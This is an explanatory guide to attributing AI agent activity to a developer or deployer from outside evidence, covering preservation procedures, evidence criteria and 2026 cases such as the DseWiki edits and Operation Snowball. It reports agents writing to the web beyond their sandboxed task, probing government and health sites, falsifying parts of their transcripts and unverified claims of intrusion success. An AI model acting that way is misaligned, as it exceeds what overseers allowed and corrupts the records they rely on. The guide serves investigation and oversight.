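# Attributing AI agent activity to a developer from outside evidence

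## What an outside observer can see, and what an attribution claims

An attribution is a reasoned claim that a named party is connected to observed activity in a specific way, such as having built or run the system behind it. AI agents now act on other people's websites and computers. People who notice this activity often can't see any AI company's records when they have to decide whether to attribute it.

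The owner of a small public website who finds thousands of automated edits, many signed with the name of an AI company, may want to know what they can fairly say about that company. This happened in 2026 at DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. Business Today (2026) reported that self-described agents made more than 15,000 edits there in about two months, about half of them under names suggesting a link to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Fortune (2026), relying on a report by independent researchers, wrote of "OpenAI's agents". Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) uses the phrase "believed to be OpenAI's". Readers can tell from this phrase that some doubt remains, but not whether the doubt is about who built the model, who ran the agents or who wanted the edits made.

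### Five claims inside one question

The question "whose agent was it?" contains five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. An AI system carried out the activity, and not a person or an ordinary script (the system claim).
2. The system ran on a given model (the model claim).
3. A given company developed that model (the developer claim).
4. A given party deployed the system in this event (the deployer claim).
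5. That party intended or instructed the act (the intent claim).

A high volume of edits is weak evidence for the system claim, since a simple script can make fifteen thousand edits. Edits that respond to one another in varied and relevant sentences are better evidence of a language model. Support for the model claim has to come from either measurable features of the output or a log from whoever hosted the model. Once the model is known, public records often identify the developer, because companies announce what they build, although a downloaded model that someone else has trained further in effect has two developers. Evidence for the deployer claim comes from accounts, payments and infrastructure. To support the intent claim, an investigator needs the instructions the agent received, which the public rarely sees.

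An agent is an AI model that carries out many steps through tools, accounts or networks. The model alone only turns input into output; the software around it, called the harness, gives it the tools and instructions that make it an agent. The developer is the person or organisation that built or trained the AI system. The deployer, who may also be the developer, is the person or organisation that ran it in the event. AI incident databases also distinguish between the two. A third party may have written the harness. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a series of case studies in which people steered agents into acting against their owners' interests, separately raises the possible responsibility of the framework developers who gave an agent unrestricted command-line access and of the company that provided the model.

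The vocabulary is not settled. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call the deployer the "operator" and the company that hosts the model the "vendor". They use "agent attribution" to mean finding the operator, so the term covers only the deployer claim.

An invented example shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Tarnwick, a company, develops a model and rents out access to it. A car-parts dealer rents that access, connects the model to a harness bought elsewhere and tells the resulting agent to compare prices on enthusiasts' websites. The agent starts saving its notes as edits to a wiki, under the username "TarnwickResearcher". The wiki's owner announces that Tarnwick's agent has vandalised the site.

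Tarnwick developed the model, so the developer claim is true. Tarnwick did not deploy the agent, and it did not intend or instruct the edits, so the deployer and intent claims are false of Tarnwick. The dealer deployed the agent but asked only for prices, so the intent claim is false of the dealer too, and it may not be true of anyone.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the same gap in *How to Count AIs* with a legal hypothetical set in 2030. A swarm of household agents uses a defence contractor's network without permission, and the logs contain an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent". They write that it would be naive to assume that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had instructed its models to do this, and that a user's malfeasance or mistake is more likely. In a variation, a person misuses a different company's model, which recruits copies of an open-source model, and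 these copies lure an innocent Claude into taking part. The name in the log would then be accurate but would still point an investigator away from the wrongdoer.

### Where the model runs decides who can answer

Many of the most capable agents rely on a hosted model, which means the deployer's software sends each request over the internet to a company that runs the model. Chocron and colleagues assume that this company keeps a record of every call for a limited time, including the input, output, time, session and account. The host can then settle the model claim and name an account. Naming an account comes close to identifying the deployer but falls short, because people resell access and steal credentials. The host also sees any instructions that reached the model, which are partial evidence of intent.

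The host need not be the developer. Chocron and colleagues point to inference providers such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which serve models that other organisations built. The developer may then have no record of the event, and an outside observer who writes to the developer has contacted the wrong company.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. When a deployer runs one on its own machines, no outside company logs the calls, and Chocron and colleagues say their method for tracing an agent to an account cannot trace such agents. Observers may still infer the model from its output, and the developer claim may follow from that. The deployer claim and the intent claim still concern the deployer. A developer's reply that it has no record of the activity is almost uninformative, because the developer would have no record whether or not its model was used.

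The developer, host and deployer of an unreleased internal model are normally the same company, and only that company can check all five claims against its records. Outsiders have no copy of the model to run for comparison. However, good evidence that the model was unreleased narrows the possible deployers to the developer, anyone it gave early access to, and anyone who stole the model.

### What each party can observe

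Chocron and colleagues describe an "observability gap" between the people who can watch an agent act and the company that can see the agent's model calls. Neither side can link the agent to an account using only its own observations. The table below breaks this gap down by five vantage points. The last column lists indicators, which are observable traces, such as addresses, account names or phrases, that an analyst uses to link events or identify a party.

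| Party | Can observe | Cannot observe | Claims within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (site owner, breached organisation) | Its own server logs, source addresses, account names, timing, what the agent wrote or changed | The model calls, the account behind them, the agent's instructions | System claim; indicators for the others |
| Bystander using public records | Published pages, edit histories, usernames, archived copies, similar traces on other sites | Server logs, network traffic, anything that vanished before someone saved it | System claim; links between sites |
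| Intermediary platform (network or account provider, model host) | Registration and traffic data for its own service; a model host also has inputs, outputs, times, sessions and accounts | What the agent did outside that service | Part of the deployer claim; for a model host, the model claim too |
| Deployer | Instructions, harness, tools, any record of the agent's steps | How the developer trained the model; other companies' agents further down the chain | Deployer and intent claims; usually the model claim |
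| Developer | For a model it hosts, the host's logs; for its own internal runs, the deployer's records as well; for copies run elsewhere, nothing | The victim's side of the event | All five for internal runs; far fewer for downloaded copies |

An outside observer sees less of any one site than its owner does, but can look at many sites. Axios reported that, after the first account of DseWiki appeared, volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

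The deployer's view is also incomplete, because a deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf. Srinivasan, writing on legal liability for systems made of several agents, describes a coordinating agent from one company that hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. The choice of agent happens while the software is running, and no person makes it. The model and developer claims then have several correct answers for one event.

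The inquiry into the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much more a company sees of its own internal runs than an outsider does. The three investigators for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to study what the agents had done and how they had reasoned.

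Chocron and colleagues think attribution from outside is possible despite the gap, because agents use much the same accounts and networks as people and leave much the same metadata. They say existing methods suffice for single incidents if investigators can combine platform records, infrastructure logs, financial trails and legal process, but they worry about the number of incidents. This view is reasonable for a police force, but an observer such as a wiki owner cannot compel anyone to hand over a financial trail, so for them the gap is wide even in a single case.

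### What cybersecurity attribution took for granted

Investigators of computer intrusions worked on this problem long before AI agents appeared. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that attribution is a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that analysts either solve it or fail to. They describe work on three levels. At the tactical or technical level, analysts ask how the intrusion worked. At the operational level, they ask what it was, meaning its overall architecture and the attacker's profile, and compare competing hypotheses. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why.

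Uncertainty tends to increase at higher levels. Forensic traces can show how an intruder got in, but investigators have to propose a motive and then test it. Additional kinds of source, such as intercepted messages, help most at the upper levels. Rid and Buchanan call the range of available sources the "aperture". The five claims show a similar pattern, with the system claim closest to the traces and the intent claim furthest from them.

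Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between attributing an incident to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his scenario, a man in Greece attacks an American military computer through the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. The man is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, whose leader is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. Which of the three attributions matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do.

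For an autonomous agent, Lin's second answer may be nobody, because no person pressed the keys for the particular act. Ordinary record-keeping has the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants observed that current logging and authentication rely on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each online action.

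Several of the clues that Rid and Buchanan catalogue also depend on a human doing the work. American prosecutors noted that the servers of five Chinese officers were active during Shanghai office hours and went quiet at lunchtime. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found slang in malware that they thought a non-native Spanish speaker would be very unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan warned that an attacker can fake working hours and language. These clues can fail without deception when the attacker is an agent, since it can work through the night and write in whatever language its task or surroundings suggest.

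Personas are also weaker evidence when the actor is an AI agent. In one of the best examples of their use, the security company CrowdStrike traced the handle "cpyy" to a named man, and his photographs to a Chinese military building in Shanghai. A handle that an agent gives itself has no such person behind it, and agents can produce handles in bulk. Agents on DseWiki used 3,700 distinct names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

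The skill and effort an attack required used to narrow the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan reason that few governments, and probably no one else, could have tested Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. That inference may still hold for an operation that needs rare physical equipment, but it is much weaker for ordinary intrusions. Chocron and colleagues recount how a lone operator used two commercial AI products to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Evidence about money and machines should remain more useful, because somebody still has to pay for the servers and the model access.

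Agents challenge the assumption of a motive more than any other assumption in attribution. Lin notes that attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have concluded that someone meant harm. Agents can cause harm that no one meant by pursuing intermediate goals that their deployers never specified. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) examines this difficulty in law through a dispute over automated trades, in which the majority of the judges looked to the programmer's state of mind. That approach was workable for a deterministic program, but the paper argues that the fiction becomes more strained the further a system's actions depart from what its developer or deployer contemplated.

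Agents also change who holds the best evidence. Rid and Buchanan concluded that only states could draw on enough kinds of sources to be highly certain who was behind the most sophisticated operations. For a hosted or internal model, a private company holds the decisive records, and it may be the same company whose name is on the edits.

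## Collecting and preserving the traces

Anyone attributing agent activity from outside has to save the traces first, because many do not last. SiliconANGLE reported that a DseWiki moderator found the agents' messages in June 2026 and started deleting them. News reports about the wiki did not appear until September, and by then an outside observer depended on copies somebody else had made.

Human rights investigators have the same problem with online videos and posts, and their rules suit this work well. The United Nations' *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022) sets standards for online research into alleged violations of international criminal, human rights and humanitarian law. It divides an investigation into online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Verification comes after preservation, so investigators save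 material before they know whether it is genuine.

Courts typically require proof that such material is authentic, along with its chain of custody, the record of everyone who has held it since its collection, according to OHCHR, the UN human rights office. A wiki owner may never go to court, but readers of an attribution will still want to know whether a file is what the collector found on the date given.

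### The procedure

1. Fix the time window and the clock. Note the first and last events seen, and convert every time to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), keeping the original time beside it.
2. Capture the page, log or file, together with its address. Save the underlying text or code as well as a screenshot, since anyone can edit an image.
3. Ask an independent web archive to save a copy, so that someone other than the collector holds a dated version.
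4. Hash the file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file changes the string. A collector who sends the hash to a third party on the day of capture can later prove that the file has stayed the same since. The hash does not prove that the file was genuine to begin with.
5. Record who collected the item, when, from where and with what tool, then add each person who handles it afterwards.
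6. Write down what the item contains separately from what the collector thinks it means.

Time zones matter because the traces of one event are often stored in several countries. A visit at 20:00 UTC on 20 June happens on 20 June in Germany but on 21 June in Canberra. An analyst who compares a German wiki with an Australian server log by date alone may miss a real match or find a false one.

A time window also helps separate the agents' visits from those of people who come to look at their traces. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI employees started visiting DseWiki after the agent activity had stopped, presumably to study it. Those visits could appear in the same server log as the agents' visits. Without an end date, an analyst might count them as evidence that OpenAI ran the agents.

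The time window may have to change as the search goes on. Transluce, an independent research lab, studied agents' use of urlquery, a free service that opens submitted links and reports the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) dates the earliest clear case to 6 March 2026. Transluce also found cruder requests from November 2025, but was less confident that the same agents had made them. A collector should keep such early material and label it as weaker evidence, because extending the main window to include it would hide the difference in confidence.

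Recording the tool used matters more now that collectors use AI agents themselves. Axios reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published DseWiki data to his own agent, told it to search for similar traces elsewhere, and was sharing new sites within hours. However, a searching agent adds its own visits to server logs and can misdescribe what it found, so a person should open and capture each page before it counts as evidence.

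The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* lists the information the International Criminal Court expects with digital evidence, including the source's identity, the original author and a chronological chain of custody. When the author may be an agent, investigators should record the account name exactly as displayed in the author field and list "OpenAI agent" with their inferences.

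The invented Tarnwick case, in which a car-parts dealer's agent saved its notes on a wiki, could produce this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Edit history of the wiki page "Brake calipers" |
| Time of events | 3 March, 09:14 to 09:52 UTC (10:14 to 10:52 on the wiki's clock) |
| Time of capture | 5 March, 16:20 UTC |
| Collector and tool | J. Ortega, in an ordinary browser, not logged in |
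| Copies | Saved page and screenshot; web archive copy made at 16:24 UTC |
| Hash | Calculated at 16:26 UTC and emailed to a colleague |
| Observation | The account "TarnwickResearcher" made 31 edits, each adding part prices |
| Inference | Software probably made the edits; the name suggests a link to Tarnwick |
| Not known | Source addresses; whether an administrator removed earlier edits |

If Tarnwick later proves that a customer ran the agent, Ortega has to correct the inference, but the observation remains valid and other people can still use it.

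### What each public source can prove

Outsiders can use six main kinds of source. Each can show that something happened at a certain time, but usually not who was responsible.

| Source | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs | A request from a given address reached the server at a given time | Who controlled the address; whether the software name in the request is accurate | Servers overwrite old entries; most owners never publish them |
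| Wiki edit histories | An account made a given change at a given time | Who ran the account; whether one operator ran several accounts | Administrators delete pages or hide revisions; the wiki closes |
| Web archives | A page had certain content when the archive copied it | What the page contained between copies; who visited it | The archive withdraws a copy; for many pages nobody ever made one |
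| Public URL-scan reports | The service opened a given link and got a given result | Who submitted the link; what happened in private scans | The service removes or hides the report |
| Package registries (public stores of reusable software) | An account published a given file under a given name | Who ran the account; what the file did on other people's machines | The publisher or the registry removes the package |
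| Exposed directories (server folders left open to the internet) | The server held certain files on the day of capture | Who wrote the files; whether their contents are true or complete | The operator closes the folder, or the hosting company shuts the server down |

Server logs are normally private, but some are public. Fortune (2026) reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. Their queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key appeared in a log that anyone could read. Such a log is good evidence of what the agents were looking for, but the key is poor evidence of who deployed them, since an agent may have found it somewhere.

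A page deleted from a wiki may survive in copies made by other people. A request for Australian prescription data was posted on DseWiki on 21 June under the name "ResearchHelperY". An administrator later deleted it, but a copy remains on collusion.wiki, a site that preserves the agents' messages. A collector who relies on such a copy should name both sites and look for a second copy, since the original is no longer available for comparison.

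Web archives are most useful for showing what a website was like at the time of the activity. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) used archived site code to question whether an agent had needed to hack the portal. Such code can show which ways into a site were available, but a collector needs the visitor's or the server's logs to learn which one the agent used.

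The public reports on urlquery cover tens of thousands of requests that agents apparently made. The set is incomplete because account holders can make their scans private. Help Net Security noted that agents tried to register an account on 14 June. Transluce therefore said it could not rule out successful attempts through private scans or other services. Finding nothing in the public reports is weak evidence that nothing happened.

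Packages can vanish even faster. According to SmarterX, a malicious Python package linked to Anthropic's Claude incidents was online for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations breached in those incidents noticed at the time. An outsider would have had about an hour to save the file from the registry, and after that would have needed a copy from someone who had downloaded it.

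### An investigation from public data alone

The cybersecurity company Asymmetric Security published *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) on 1 October 2026. The report describes 48 hours of work investigating activity that targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. The investigators used only publicly available data.

The investigators think the agents began with ordinary research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation. The traces include searches for prescription statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, trade figures from the UN's trade and development body, and university statistics from Data USA, a portal for American government data. They also found probes of other websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US Securities and Exchange Commission,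 the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

Majid and colleagues separate attempted from successful access. At Climate Reanalyzer, a climate data site, they found requests for files that could have revealed non-public information, but no evidence that any succeeded. They found the same for a civil rights data service at the US Department of Education. They did find successful access to staging environments, which are versions of a website used for testing before release. Some of these requests returned data, but as far as the investigators know, it was all already public.

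The investigators' conclusions in each case depended on whether the request, the response, or both had survived. Several of the requests are preserved in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive whose links give the time of each copy to the second. A preserved request proves that an attempt was made, but proving that it succeeded also requires the response, such as data visible in a scan report. If only the request survives, a collector can write "no evidence of success" but not "the attempt failed".

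The investigation could not settle whether the agents accessed sensitive data, which is probably what victims care about most. Some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, and Majid and colleagues say this made it impossible to rule out such access from public information alone. OpenAI, which was able to search more, said in a statement carried by Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that its review had found no evidence that anyone's patient records were accessed. That finding should rest on fuller records than any outsider has, but OpenAI is an interested party and outsiders cannot check it.

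Majid and colleagues largely took the link to OpenAI as a starting point. They introduce their subject as "reported rogue OpenAI agent activity", and their headline findings concern access, reconnaissance and missing records. They draw on messages preserved at collusion.wiki and credit Transluce with the earlier report on the Department of Education service. Transluce had done more to identify whose agents were involved. It directly linked the activity at the Australian institute and at Data USA to a group of agents that OpenAI had publicly confirmed as its own, but did not claim the same direct link for a third target, the University of New Mexico's digital library.

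OpenAI's confirmation therefore doesn't automatically cover every website on the longer list. OpenAI separately acknowledged activity on several Australian government sites, which strengthens the attribution for the Australian part of the list. For the Mayo Clinic or the International Energy Agency, a careful collector would record the probe, cite Majid and colleagues for it, and note that attributing it to OpenAI depends on linking it to the confirmed group. Two reports that both take the OpenAI link from Transluce count as one piece of evidence for that link.

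### Operation Snowball

An exposed directory can reveal far more than a website's public traces. Malbear Labs, a non-profit that analyses malware, published its account of what it called Operation Snowball on 8 November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported that an AI agent had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its infrastructure. Malbear found the agent's working directory during a routine sweep for open directories. The directory contained more than 70 session transcripts, as well as reports written by the agent.

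These files support the system claim. They also identify the model as DeepSeek Flash, so the developer claim points to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Press accounts leave it unclear where the model ran. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that a custom framework ran on DeepSeek Flash, while *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, described a version of the model found inside the server. Investigators need to know where the model ran to tell whether they can turn to a host's logs next.

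The deployer remained unknown. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Malbear said only that the evidence fitted an operator of Chinese origin, and did not link the campaign to any government. Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said the operator's messages and the agent's replies were both in Chinese. This is direct evidence of the language of the sessions, but weaker evidence of the operator's origin, and weaker still of where they live or whom they work for. The model's Chinese origin adds almost nothing, because people in many countries use DeepSeek's models.

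The operator was not identified, but their written instructions survived, so the evidence of intent was much better than the evidence of identity. In the messages, the operator set a target range, put three internal machines off limits and followed up on the agent's list of vulnerabilities. Pham concluded that the agent was not rogue and had done what its operator set it up to do.

The agent's claims about its own success need separate treatment. It reported reaching subscriber billing records and a database that Malbear described as holding millions of patient records. Infosecurity Magazine noted that Malbear's post does not say whether anyone checked these claims with a victim, what the agent took, or whether all 13 organisations were breached. Știrile ProTV still reported access to millions of medical records as fact. It also reported that the agent gave itself points for each successful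 intrusion and had reached 3,725 when Pham found it. The score records what the agent counted as success, and nobody outside the operation had audited it.

Even a complete transcript does not prove that every action in it took place. In the Hugging Face inquiry, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A collector should look for evidence outside the agent's narration that matches it, such as a victim's log entry or a file whose owner recognises it. Other files in the same directory can also help. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an exposed server whose logs and files documented both an automated process for scoring successful intrusions and an operator's later checks of the stolen data.

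A directory sometimes contains a name. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* recounts how the malware research group OALABS received an intruder's working folder, which held more than 1,000 sessions of the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI). In one session, the operator had asked for help with a CV that included a real name and education history. OALABS first treated the CV as a possible plant and later concluded that it was the operator's. On the first day, the right entry would have been "the folder contains a CV in this name", with the link to the operator left open.

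### Legal and ethical limits on the collector

A collector must never use credentials found in the traces, even to check whether they work. The access key in the Vanderbilt log belonged to someone, and its appearance in a public log did not give others permission to use it. A test login may be a crime. It also adds the collector's activity to the evidence, and the account's owner may mistake it for the agent's. The collector should tell the owner or the service that issued the key, and black out the key in anything published.

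The same restraint applies to an agent's requests. Repeating one to see whether it would have succeeded does to the victim what the agent did. CloudSEK, a security company that analysed another operator's working directory, worked from a static local copy and states that it ran no attacker code and did not connect to attacker or victim systems. Outsiders can do the same with archived pages and scan reports.

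It is less clear whether a collector may copy an exposed directory. Laws on unauthorised access differ between countries, and the lack of a password does not necessarily make copying legal. The directory may also contain stolen personal data, which the collector has no more right to hold than the thief does. OALABS had a stronger legal position in one respect, because it got its folder from the owner of the server where the intruder had stored it. Someone without such permission should take legal advice before downloading anything. If the directory contains medical records, a list of the files with their sizes and hashes may be enough for attribution without opening the records.

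Collectors also have duties to the people under attack. When Rapid7, another security company, found exposed material from a cryptocurrency theft campaign, much of the infrastructure was still in use or under development, and the company notified providers and authorities while the operation was active. Such a warning can lead to a shutdown that destroys the exposed material, so there is good reason to capture it first, but the capture should take minutes or hours. If an agent is still inside someone's network, a more complete collection does not justify leaving the victim uninformed.

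## Criteria for linking agents to a developer

A saved trace helps identify a developer only if it would probably look different if somebody else's agents had left it. A username containing "OpenAI" looks the same whether an OpenAI agent, a customer's agent or a prankster chose it. A visit from an IP address that OpenAI itself holds is much harder for a prankster to arrange.

The usual clues fall under six criteria. An analyst can read most of them from saved pages and logs, while the last depends on the company, so it makes sense to take them in this order:

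1. Self-identification: an agent's own statement, in a name or message, of what it is or who made it.
2. Network registration: the organisation that a public registry lists as the holder of the address a visit came from.
3. Task content: what the agents were trying to find out or produce.
4. Harness traces: signs of the harness, such as time limits, tools or a date it gave the agent.
5. Timing: whether the activity changed when the company is known to have acted.
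6. Admission: the company's statement that the agents were its own.

The analyst should ask three questions about each clue. How many other developers' agents could have left it? How hard would it be to forge? Could a single cause, such as one forger, have produced both this clue and the others?

| Criterion | Specific to one developer? | Easily forged? | Independent of the other clues? | Claims it can support |
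|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Yes, if the name is accurate | Very easily | No; whoever writes the names can also write the messages | Developer, weakly |
| Network registration | Low for a rented cloud address, high for a company's own | Hard for the address; easy for the software name sent with a request | Mostly | Developer or deployer, depending on the address |
| Task content | Low, unless the task is unpublished and known to be the company's | Easily for a few messages, laboriously for thousands | No; the same author could supply names and tasks | System; the kind of deployer |
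| Harness traces | Low until there is a confirmed sample to compare | Hard before anyone publishes a sample | Partly; the harness also shapes names and tasks | Deployer; links between sites |
| Timing | Fairly high | Hard, unless the forger can see the company's visits | Mostly | Developer or host; deployer in part |
| Admission | High | Hard, though a company can word it narrowly | Yes, if the company checked its own records | Any of the five, depending on the wording |

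### The evidence on DseWiki

Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, their analysis of DseWiki, on 4 September 2026, along with a downloadable copy of the agents' posts. They could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not the agents' internal reasoning, which OpenAI holds. They called their account of events a "best guess".

The researchers found about 18,000 posts and more than 3,700 self-given names. Other counts are lower. ABC Color's *Agentes de OpenAI usaron una web alemana para comunicarse entre ellos* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. A later version of the researchers' own page gives about 17,000 apparent agent edits on DseWiki alone. These differences hardly affect the attribution, but anyone quoting a total should state which sites it covers and the date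 of the count. One agent can use several names, so the number of names is not the number of agents.

Half of the account names suggest a link to OpenAI, but they are only weak evidence that OpenAI is the developer, because anyone could have typed them. An analyst needs different evidence to attribute the other accounts, whose names don't suggest a link.

Some usernames contain evidence besides the developer's name. "OAIResearchMar26" and "OpenAIJul3Watcher" also contain dates, and Von Arx and colleagues think this is because each agent had been told it was running on a different, randomly assigned date. A forger would easily think of using OpenAI's name but would be less likely to think of giving thousands of accounts inconsistent dates. The date is therefore better treated as a harness trace, even though it appears in a username.

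**Network addresses.** About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents out computers. Von Arx and colleagues describe OpenAI as the frontier AI company most reliant on Azure, so the addresses modestly support the claim that OpenAI deployed the agents. But many other organisations also run software on Azure, so 98.5% is not the probability that OpenAI was responsible.

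Another group of addresses points more specifically to OpenAI. ChatGPT-User, the tool that OpenAI's models use to fetch web pages on demand, usually visited the same page within several minutes of an edit from Azure. The researchers counted 380,901 requests in June alone from addresses that OpenAI lists for this tool. Anyone can put the tool's name in a request, but it is much harder to send one from a listed address. The visits are therefore good evidence that whoever ran the agents was using an OpenAI service. This supports attributing the agents to OpenAI but does not show which model was involved.

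IP addresses are weaker evidence of who deployed an agent than of which developer's system it used. According to OpenAI's guidance for website owners, ChatGPT-User may visit a page when somebody asks ChatGPT or a customised version of it a question. A customer's visits can therefore come from the same addresses as OpenAI's own. The guidance also says that ChatGPT-User does not crawl the web automatically, so hundreds of thousands of requests alongside automated edits look unusual for ordinary customers, but they don't rule out a large customer.

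**Tasks.** The agents answered timed series of questions, usually five, on topics such as tobacco use in the United States in 1990. Many received questions that other agents had already answered. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters that the researchers recognised AI agents by this focus on technical questions and by their superhuman speed. The agents' exchange of answers and advice is better evidence for the system claim than their speed.

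The tasks also suggest what kind of deployer to look for. Repeated questions with strict time limits resemble a test or training exercise. Von Arx and colleagues could not find the questions among public evaluations and were unsure whether the agents were being trained or evaluated. The evidence fits an AI company well, but it would also fit a contractor that builds tests for AI companies.

**Harness traces.** In one example, the agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, 43 minutes and 30 seconds of "downtime", and then as little as 65 seconds for a later question. The agents had command-line access in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and their task apparently allowed them to read the web but not write to it. These details identify OpenAI only if the analyst already knows that OpenAI's harness works this way. They do show that one harness probably ran many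 of the agents, and investigators can look for the same pattern elsewhere.

**Timing.** The first visit from an OpenAI-related address came on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped editing on 22 June, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days, and made only some further edits on 1 and 2 July. The press figures for the posts, the names, the first visit and the stop match the researchers' own.

Thirteen of the visiting addresses fall inside blocks that a public registry lists under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because they showed very similar browsing patterns. The registry is direct evidence for the 13, but the attribution of the 42 depends on a judgement about behaviour. On 26 June, 33 of these 55 addresses visited the wiki.

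The researchers' timeline originally called the visitors "OpenAI-related IP addresses" and later changed this to "OpenAI employee IP addresses". The original wording is closer to the evidence, because a registry identifies the organisation that holds an address, not the person using it.

The visit is weaker evidence of a link to OpenAI than the stop that followed. OpenAI's staff had a reason to look at pages that named the company, whoever had written them, so a hoax might have attracted the same visit. But OpenAI could not easily have stopped a stranger's agents the next day. A moderator's deletions are unlikely to explain the stop, because the moderator was already deleting pages by 19 June and the agents responded by making backups. The agents had posted about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, so their activity was near its height when it ended.

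The visit and the stop are evidence that OpenAI could control the agents, which makes it likely that OpenAI developed or hosted the model. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI deployed the agents, because a company that hosts a model can also cut off a customer's access. They are not evidence that OpenAI wanted the edits. Von Arx told Seetharaman and Satter that this seemed "extremely unlikely", and the restriction on writing to the web is a good reason to agree with her.

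### What OpenAI said before and after publication

Before publication, OpenAI told Seetharaman and Satter that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen. Reuters and the researchers had both declined to give it a copy. Its spokesperson did say that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had already analysed some of the material the day before, so this apparent knowledge of the incident does not prove that the company knew about the agents from its own records.

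Two sources familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier. Their account was valuable corroboration because it did not depend on the wiki's usernames or logs, but readers could not assess the sources themselves.

After publication, OpenAI told EFE that it was reviewing the report and would not describe the incident as a hack. ABC Color reported that the OpenAI spokesperson did not confirm that the agents belonged to the company. A careful writer on 4 September would therefore have recorded that outside researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI on circumstantial evidence, and that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

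The position changed on 5 September, when Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprinted a statement in which OpenAI referred to the "wiki incident" as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". OpenAI called the incident an instance of misalignment, the industry's term for an AI system acting against its makers' intentions. The statement confirmed that the agents were OpenAI's and in effect denied that OpenAI had intended their actions.

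"Our agents" most naturally means agents that OpenAI ran as well as built, so the statement also strongly supports the deployer claim. But OpenAI did not say whether the agents were in training, under evaluation or in use by customers, and its remarks about disclosure mention training, evaluation and deployment together. It also did not name a model or give any dates. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) adds that the company did not immediately answer a request for details of what it had known.

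The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The report also supports attributing the activity to OpenAI, because a company is unlikely to report an incident to a regulator as its own if it thinks a stranger invented it.

In its admission, OpenAI wrote of "several internet sites" but did not list them. Axios reported on 10 September that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki.

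### Combining the clues

Suppose that OpenAI had stayed silent. An analyst would have had to decide how far the other clues, taken together, supported the claim. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how to combine them. In its odds form, it is:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the clue if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio can be small even when the clue is likely if the claim is true, because the clue may also be likely if the claim is false.

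In this example, which uses invented numbers, an analyst is assessing whether a certain company developed the agents' model. Before considering the clues, the analyst puts the odds at 1:4, a probability of 20%.

| Clue | Probability if the company developed the model | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that mention the company | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Tasks that resemble the company's tests | 40% | 10% | 4 |
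| A visit from the company, then a stop | 50% | 5% | 10 |

Multiplying everything gives 1/4 × 3 × 4 × 10 = 30. The odds are now 30:1, or a probability of 30/31, about 97%.

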